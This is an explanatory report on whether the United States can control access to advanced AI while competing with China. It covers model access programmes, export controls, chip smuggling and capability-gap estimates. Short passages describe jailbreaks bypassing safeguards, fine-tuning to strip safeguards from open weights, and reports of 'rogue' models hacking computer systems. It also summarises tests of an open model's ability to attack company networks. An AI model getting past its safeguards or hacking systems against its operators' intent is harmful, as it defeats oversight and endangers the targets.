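# Can the United States keep control over how advanced AI is used during its race with China, and what would losing it look like?

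## What control over the use of AI means

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and Chinese developers are some months behind American ones. The US government tries to decide who can obtain the most capable American systems and the chips that run them.

By April 2026, Anthropic, an American AI company, had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. Someone had to decide who would get it, because a bank or a hospital could use it to repair its own systems, but a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service could use it to break into them.

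Anthropic made the first decision itself. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of its access programme, it named eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and opened the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements. In October it moved the members into one of three access tiers, to which other security teams can apply. The list could not restrict access to models this capable for long. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without protections against misuse.

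Control over use is the power to decide who obtains an AI capability, on what terms and for what purposes, to detect how it is used, and to withdraw it later. Anthropic restricted access to one AI model to members on a list it drew up. Members were to use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Once their free credits ran out, they would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. Anthropic could detect how the model was used because requests went to computers that it or a cloud partner operated. For a later model, Claude Fable 5, it kept customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the restrictions. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for every customer because of a government order against access by foreign nationals,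 according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

### Models, compute and weights

How much of this control anyone can have depends on what exactly changes hands, and understanding that requires some knowledge of how developers make and run a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes development in stages. In pre-training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for example by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

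Running a model, called inference, is separate from training it. Chips have to compute a response each time someone asks a question or sets a task, so both training and inference need compute, the processing power of AI chips. Recent models also work through problems in explicit steps before they answer, which makes inference take more compute. A country short of chips can have a good model but too little capacity to run it for many users.

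Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training, so who can use it depends on whether the weights are guarded or given away.

Developers host some models and publish the weights of others. The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the developer owns or rents. Users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another, and receive only the answers. When a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and alter it. Between these two options, a developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers, or release a model in steps and watch for trouble at each one.

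Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, but users can get past them with prompts called jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote in its June statement that it suspects no provider can currently prevent jailbreaks altogether. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers in tests could bypass safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. Developers respond by combining several protections, so that if a request gets past one, another may stop it.

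### Chips, hosted models and downloaded weights

The four parts of control come out very differently for the three things that a foreign user might get hold of.

| Part of control | Chip sold abroad | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining | The government can refuse a licence before shipment | The developer can refuse an account | Anyone can download them and pass on copies |
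| Terms | The buyer can promise a certain use, but the chip will run other programs too | Contract and safeguards apply to each request | A licence may forbid some uses, but users can strip out the safeguards |
| Detection | Someone has to find out where the chip is and what it is running | The developer can monitor requests | The developer has no view of use on other people's machines |
| Withdrawal | The seller cannot recall the chip, and a halt to new sales takes years to bite | The developer can close one account or all of them within a day | Nobody can recall the copies |

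The right-hand column draws largely on a 2024 study of open-weight models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot rescind access or moderate what users do. Removing the file from a popular download site does little once people have copies. Mistral AI, a French company, released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which no single party can stop distribution. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. This takes far less computing power and skill than building a model.

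Some control remains even after a person has downloaded a model's weights. Large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, as NTIA noted, so someone with the weights of a very large model may still need to rent machines, and the owner of those machines can refuse.

The difference between renting and selling also matters for chips. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, argued that if the United States sold chips to China and later regretted it, stopping the sales would take a few years to have an effect. If Chinese developers used American cloud services instead, the United States could in principle shut them off at once. The host, Sebastian Mallaby, objected that this would require knowing which accounts are Chinese, and McGuire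 conceded that this was complicated. The same problem arises well beyond cloud computing. If a provider cannot tell who its users are, the power to withdraw access from a particular user is of little use, and the provider is left with the crude option of cutting off everyone.

### What an export licence does

The main legal instrument is the export control, which predates AI. It is a requirement to obtain a government licence before sending goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for commercial items, including those that also have military uses. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's technical characteristics, its destination, who will use it and what for. The same chip may therefore need a licence for one country but not for another.

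An item can count as exported without crossing a border. *BIS Deemed Exports Module*, the bureau's training text, defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. This matters to AI companies with foreign engineers, and the June order against Anthropic covered the company's own foreign employees.

A government can also grant a licence for reasons of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second-best AI chip, to China in exchange for a payment to the US government.

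Licensing mostly controls the transfer itself. A licensing office can stop a shipment or attach conditions to it, but it has a much harder time seeing or changing what happens in a foreign data centre two years later.

### The actors

Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Three American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have a clear lead in building them, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the Trump administration. Its August 2026 article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among the American companies building frontier models, and gives DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as Chinese examples. The technology group Alibaba is another major Chinese developer.

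No country makes advanced AI chips alone. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The machines TSMC needs come largely from five firms: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States. Companies throughout this chain use American technology, and as McGuire explained, US officials have used this to claim authority over chips that foreign companies make abroad.

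Cloud companies rent out the finished machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest American cloud companies, also all offered Mythos Preview to Anthropic's chosen partners. They know things about their customers that chip makers and governments don't.

Several parts of the US government are involved in controlling how AI is used, and their powers overlap. The Commerce Department administers export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. The BIS guidance page *Determine what is subject to the EAR* lists other departments with export powers, including the State Department for defence articles and the Treasury for embargoes and sanctions.

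President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under its voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and can choose those partners together with the government. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. By July, though, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The administration completed the framework in August. It had still not published the text in October, so outsiders were unsure which models the framework covered, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American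 Progress article, so the two are not independent sources.

The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War) wants to buy the best models for military work. Its National Security Agency (NSA) also decides which models are capable enough at hacking to fall under the June framework. The department has been in a dispute with Anthropic since February 2026, and the administration has gone to court to have the company designated a "supply chain risk".

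JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes Washington as betting on the most capable models, while Beijing puts more weight on spreading cheap, good-enough ones through its economy and selling Chinese technology abroad. Beijing, too, has been tightening its control over its frontier models, according to Li's *AI's new gatekeepers* (2026).

### Being ahead, governing companies and controlling AI systems

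People often use "control" of AI to mean one of three things: that the United States is ahead of China, that the US government can direct American companies, or that people can direct the AI systems themselves. A country can have any one of these without the others.

If an American model reaches some level of ability in April and a Chinese model reaches it in December, the United States has an eight-month lead over China. During those months, American decisions about who gets the capability matter a great deal. But the lead does not put the government in charge of those decisions. The United States was ahead when Anthropic, a private company, chose its first partners for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had been talking to US officials, but the executive order that gave the government a part in choosing partners came two months later.

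A government can also have authority over AI companies without leading in AI. China comes close to being an example, since its government is tightening its hold on developers who trail the Americans. The United States could end up in the same position if a Chinese developer published the weights of a model as capable as Fable 5. Washington could still order Anthropic to switch its model off, and Anthropic would have to comply, but only Anthropic's customers would lose the capability. An administration could also use its authority for purposes that don't help the United States compete with China. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to models and deny it to the other.

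Control of the AI systems themselves means that a model does what its operators intend and stops when they tell it to, which is primarily an engineering problem. American policy recognises this as a separate requirement. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security called for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Center for American Progress already refers to numerous incidents in which "rogue" models hacked computer systems. The United States could be well ahead of China and have firm authority over every American developer, yet still deploy a system that its operators could not steer.

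Solving that problem would not determine who gets to use the system. A model that follows instructions perfectly does so for whoever is running it, including someone who has stolen the weights.

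## How far China is behind, and what each side does with its AI

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. But the estimates depend heavily on the test, and those for Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model of the summer, range from five weeks to six months.

### Measuring the lead in months

Analysts measure the lead by testing models from both countries on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They then check how long ago an American model first matched the best Chinese model's current score. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is how long China will take to reach today's best American score. It matters more to an official deciding whether to restrict a new model, but it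 is a forecast.

An American model rarely has exactly the same score as the Chinese model being compared, so analysts can report the release dates of the American models that scored just below and just above it. They can also fit a line through each country's best scores over time and measure the distance between the lines. Fitted lines depend less on when particular models happened to be released, but they respond slowly to a sudden jump, so a real catch-up could look like noise for some months.

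Combining scores from many benchmarks takes a statistical model. CAISI (2026) borrowed one from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. If model *i* has capability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

When a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, the model solves the task half the time. CAISI finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures, then puts capability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In April 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 performed much like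 GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI used that gap as its estimate of the lag.

Epoch AI, a research institute, runs a similar index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Converting a gap in index points into months adds uncertainty. Epoch AI calculated that in 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 index points, or four months. But it also found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. The top score may have risen faster than usual this year, in which case each point would represent less time.

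### Why the estimates disagree

On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about as good as American models that were two months old. DeepSeek's technical paper put V4 three to six months behind, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted. CAISI's estimate of eight months came largely from benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, including one that CAISI built and keeps private. Developers can train a model towards a public test, and questions from public tests also end up in training data. CAISI's result doesn't prove that either happened, since DeepSeek may simply have reported the tests on which V4 was strong. But CAISI's estimate is more credible than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw the results.

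The choice of index matters as much. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, scaling01 found Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index. Fitted lines gave 2.9 and 6.1 months, respectively. More than half of the Artificial Analysis score came from tasks for AI agents and short coding problems, which are commercially useful and relatively easy to train for. The Epoch AI figure has a weakness too, because scaling01 computed it within days of the launch from a small set of benchmarks.

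Percentages can make the lead look smaller than it is. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index had found a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models, and described this as near parity. But once both countries' models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, the test can no longer distinguish them, even if they are many months apart.

All these methods also count from the day of public release. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 suspected that in July several American developers were holding back their strongest models because they did not know what the government would allow, which would make the true lead longer. Moonshot AI, the Chinese start-up behind the Kimi models, also held back some of what it could build. It measured how well Kimi K3.1 Pro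 could write working exploits and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Tests of the public version may therefore understate Moonshot's abilities.

### The test of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which made it by far the largest open-weight model. Moonshot claimed that it performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely on sale (Gordon, 2026). But K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. None of the 35 tested hacking.

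Two government bodies, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), ran two tests on Kimi K3. They published their findings a week after the launch, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, and gives it points for each stage it reaches. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 never reached the last stage, at which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine, whereas the top American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

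The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with some access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm.

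The assessment was preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score is less certain than the other models' scores because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, while K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. For a criminal without special access to an American model, K3 was therefore a better tool than the scores suggest.

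The published results are scores, not estimates in months. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire interpreted the assessment as placing K3 about six months behind in hacking, and he put China six to eight months behind overall. He also reported the White House's allegation that Moonshot got this far using banned American chips and data taken from American models.

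China could take longer than six months to produce a Mythos-class model. Based on the trend on Epoch AI's index, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview's general ability around March 2027, 11 months after that model was announced. This falls within the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic expected other developers in general to take.

### Autumn 2026

The commentator She Zongming described the two months after K3 as a lull for Chinese developers, who released mostly small, fast models while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released one flagship after another (佘, 2026, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*). Moonshot ended the lull on 23 October with K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. *Introducing Kimi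 K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on its index, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58. No open-weight model had come so close to the top before. The weights are now available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*).

Six weeks later, on 8 December, American companies held all ten top places on the same index, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, had 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, which widened the gap from 3 points to 18.

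New American models account for only part of this. In a little over a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18. Most of the remaining nine points probably come from a change in the index. The new version gives 60% of the weight to non-public questions and 55% to complex agent tasks. If so, the old index made Chinese models look closer than they were because it relied more on public questions, the same pattern CAISI found with DeepSeek V4.

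Other recent estimates of the lag vary. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro reached the level of an earlier American model within 93 days, as measured by Progress Index v1. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

Chinese commentators give several reasons why the American lead might keep growing. 钛媒体's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026) cites limited computing power, fewer chances to learn from American models' outputs, and the growing use of AI to develop new AI. According to Huxiu, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1%. If better models speed up research, the country that has them first could pull further ahead, and past lags would be a poor guide to future ones.

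China's lag in months also reflects the help its developers currently get from the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they derive from the United States. If American policy changed how much they could derive, the lag would change too.

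### The lead differs by field

CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how uneven the lead is. These are the shares of tasks that it and GPT-5.5 solved:

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Software, public test | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
| Software, private test | PortBench | 78% | 44% |
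| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |

American and Chinese models are close in mathematics and science, partly because the tests have become too easy to show a difference. The gap is widest in hacking and on tasks the developers could not see beforehand. The hacking gap matters more for control over use, because hacking is the ability that Anthropic and the government have tried hardest to restrict.

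Chinese models used to be clearly cheaper than American ones, but the gap has shrunk. V4 was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, K3 cost $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million produced, three to four times as much as its predecessor and the same as the standard rate for Claude Sonnet 5. Moonshot then priced K3.1 Pro at $2 and $10, the same as GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Opus 5.5.

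Token prices can mislead, because one model may need many more tokens than another to finish the same task. Artificial Analysis also measures the cost of a whole task. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 points at $1.01 per task, while the Chinese model GLM-5.4 scored 42 points at $5.08, according to 虎嗅网.

According to Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index, China leads in research publications and robots, while the United States leads in notable models, by 50 to 30, and in private investment ($285.9 billion).

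### Several races at once

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are not only trying to build the most capable model but also competing in other ways, because of both the constraints on their industry and Beijing's priorities. One of these is cost. A company that cannot get enough chips to build the largest models has good reason to make smaller ones cheap, especially when its government wants AI used in factories and offices and so has reason to encourage it.

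Wu (2026), in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, goes further and suggests that having the best models may not matter, because China's are good enough and cheaper than the American ones. The economic case is plausible. A bank that wants to sort its customers' letters gains little from using the world's best model, and a model that millions of firms use may add more to an economy than a better one that few can afford. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, found Chinese open-weight models four months behind and drastically cheaper to use.

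The argument is weaker for security. An intelligence service that wants to break into a well-defended network needs a model that can do it, and many copies of a less capable model are a poor substitute. Some recent evidence also weakens the economic case. Tasks on GLM-5.4 are not especially cheap, and K3 is too large for an ordinary computer, so its users need data-centre chips that come mostly from American companies, as McGuire pointed out.

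China's large number of capable AI developers is an advantage that rankings of single models miss. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of capable Chinese developers that take turns in the lead. In the past year, for example, the leading Chinese model came from DeepSeek in April, Moonshot in July and MiniMax in December. If Washington managed to hold back one of these companies, another could take its place.

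### Military and intelligence use

Both countries' armed forces use commercial AI models, but most of the public evidence is procurement notices, patents and announcements. These show what a military asked for or what a company says it sold, but seldom how soldiers use it.

Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records for *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025). It found a dozen tenders from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) that year that referred to DeepSeek's models, and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle, the P60, which it said ran on DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support tasks by itself. Reuters could not confirm that all of the products in these records exist. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging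 Technology at Georgetown University, examined 2,857 AI-related Chinese military contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Many went to younger private firms and universities as well as to the traditional state-owned arms makers, which makes it harder for the United States to identify military buyers by name.

The PLA's researchers have used American models too. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Science had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the researchers already had the weights.

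American use is better documented, though mainly by the buyers and sellers. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and said that agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using them. By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, though that ceiling is a poor guide to actual spending. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offered Google's Gemini to about three million military, civilian and contractor staff. The Pentagon rents most of these models from companies that set their own terms, so it can end up in conflict with a supplier over how it may use them, as it has with Anthropic since February 2026.

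## What the chip export rules restrict, and how they are evaded

Chinese AI developers rely heavily on American chips. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank.

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep its most powerful AI chips away from Chinese companies. The companies have obtained them anyway, by smuggling them through other countries or renting them in data centres abroad. Smuggling was always illegal, but renting was generally legal until November 2026, when the US government began to require licences for larger rentals.

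### From the 2022 rule to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls on 7 October 2022 to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The controls required exporters to get a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and BIS refused those licences by default, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026).

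The 2022 limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed that connection on two models, the A800 and the H800, and sold them to China with most of their computing power intact. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test. It also began to require a licence for any sale of a controlled chip to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chip was going, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. A Chinese company could no longer get around the rules by buying chips through a subsidiary in Singapore.

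In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended license requirements to most of the world. Close allies could have bought freely, most other countries would have faced limits on quantity, and China would have stayed barred. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In November 2026, BIS formally repealed most of the rule, including a control on model weights.

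By then the administration had also made it legally possible to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. Under a January rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), officials review applications to sell such chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. A seller may export to China no more than half the volume it supplies to American customers. The bureau still presumes refusal for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so Alibaba could hope to get H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou but should expect a refusal for one in Malaysia.

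Meanwhile, Congress was considering limits on renting chips through the cloud. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls the two developments mixed signals about US goals. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits to Chinese companies throughout.

### How a chip is classified

The rules measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP):

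TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip is working with. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It performs twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

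A data-centre chip falls into the strictest category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92, according to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this second test, a manufacturer could divide one powerful chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and sell them as a set. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19, so it is well above both limits.

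Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to stay under the limits. Its TPP is about 2,370 and its density about 2.9, but it has a lot of fast memory, which TPP does not measure and which is very important for running models. The January 2026 rule also covers memory speed. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies because it has the same processor as the H100 and its memory moves 4,800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, does not qualify because its TPP is about 36,000.

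### Smuggling through third countries

Until November 2026 an exporter could send H100s to Singapore or Malaysia without a licence, as long as the buyer had no Chinese parent company. Smugglers therefore used front companies there that looked local. A front company would order servers containing the chips and tell the supplier that they were for its own data centre. The supplier shipped them lawfully, and the front company or a freight agent then sent them on to China, with false paperwork if necessary. The supplier might know nothing about this second shipment, which happened far from any American official.

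Smugglers have also worked from inside the United States. In October 2025 Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to the Justice Department, they and others used false shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At around $30,000 a chip, that would be about 5,000 chips.

The case of Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, is potentially far larger, but no court has tested the charges. On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment accusing the head of a Chinese electronics company of conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China on Megaspeed's behalf, according to AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that three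 executives were charged and links the case to earlier allegations about servers built by the American company Super Micro.

Suspicions about Megaspeed go well beyond the indictment. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that the company is suspected of funnelling at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. That would be nearly 50 times the value of the chips in the Hao Global case.

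Estimates of total smuggling are rough. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) drew on indictments and press investigations and found evidence of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100.) Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI put the true total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with 90% confidence. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Even the low end rests partly on allegations that no court has examined. But the chips in the Hao Global case come to less than 1% of the median, so convictions are a poor guide to how much smuggling there is.

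Smuggling is attractive because the risk is low and smuggled chips are much better than what Chinese developers can buy legally. CNAS pointed out that China has a long history of smuggling American technology and that this has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties.

BIS has tried to make front companies harder to use. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. Six weeks later it suspended the change for a year, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to PRIA's *Commerce Seeks Comments on Foreign Tech Availability Rules*. The suspension matters less for advanced chips, because a subsidiary of a Chinese company already needs a licence to buy them anywhere. A front company with no Chinese owner on paper can evade both the ownership rule and the licence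 requirement unless someone finds out who really controls it.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. For example, a company in Malaysia might buy chips for its own data centre and sign a contract letting the developer use them over the internet. The developer uploads its data and code, trains a model, and downloads the weights. If the provider later cuts off access, the developer keeps any model it has already trained.

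This was legal because of how BIS interpreted the word "export". In January 2009 it advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stayed where they were, and the customer received only the results of computation. BIS gave this advice well before anyone trained models on tens of thousands of chips, but it remained in force as the rules on shipping chips became stricter.

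Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, told a Senate committee in December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. He called remote access a "feature" of the old policy, not a loophole, which is a fair description of the law. So the old rules kept chips out of Chinese buildings but did not stop Chinese developers from using them.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of breaching the export rules by both owning and renting restricted chips. He wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The GB300 is one of the Blackwell products that the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies.

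Moonshot broke a rule that had applied worldwide since 2023 if it bought the servers without a licence, but if it only rented time on a Thai company's servers, BIS's own advice suggests that this was legal. Kratsios's post doesn't settle how much of K3's training took place on chips of either kind. The government was investigating Moonshot in July (Li, 2026, *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1*). Nvidia's head disputed the accusation (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*), which remains unproven.

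### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the government released a 132-page rule on renting, which took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it came into force without waiting for public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

Under the central provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same requirement applies to anyone who re-exports chips from one foreign country to another or transfers them within a country. Officials decide on applications case by case.

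"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Capacity in "linked data centers" counts together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips among them. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

The rule also applies if a data centre buys its chips for local customers and later starts providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies. The operator needs a licence at that point. Data centres that were already doing so when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

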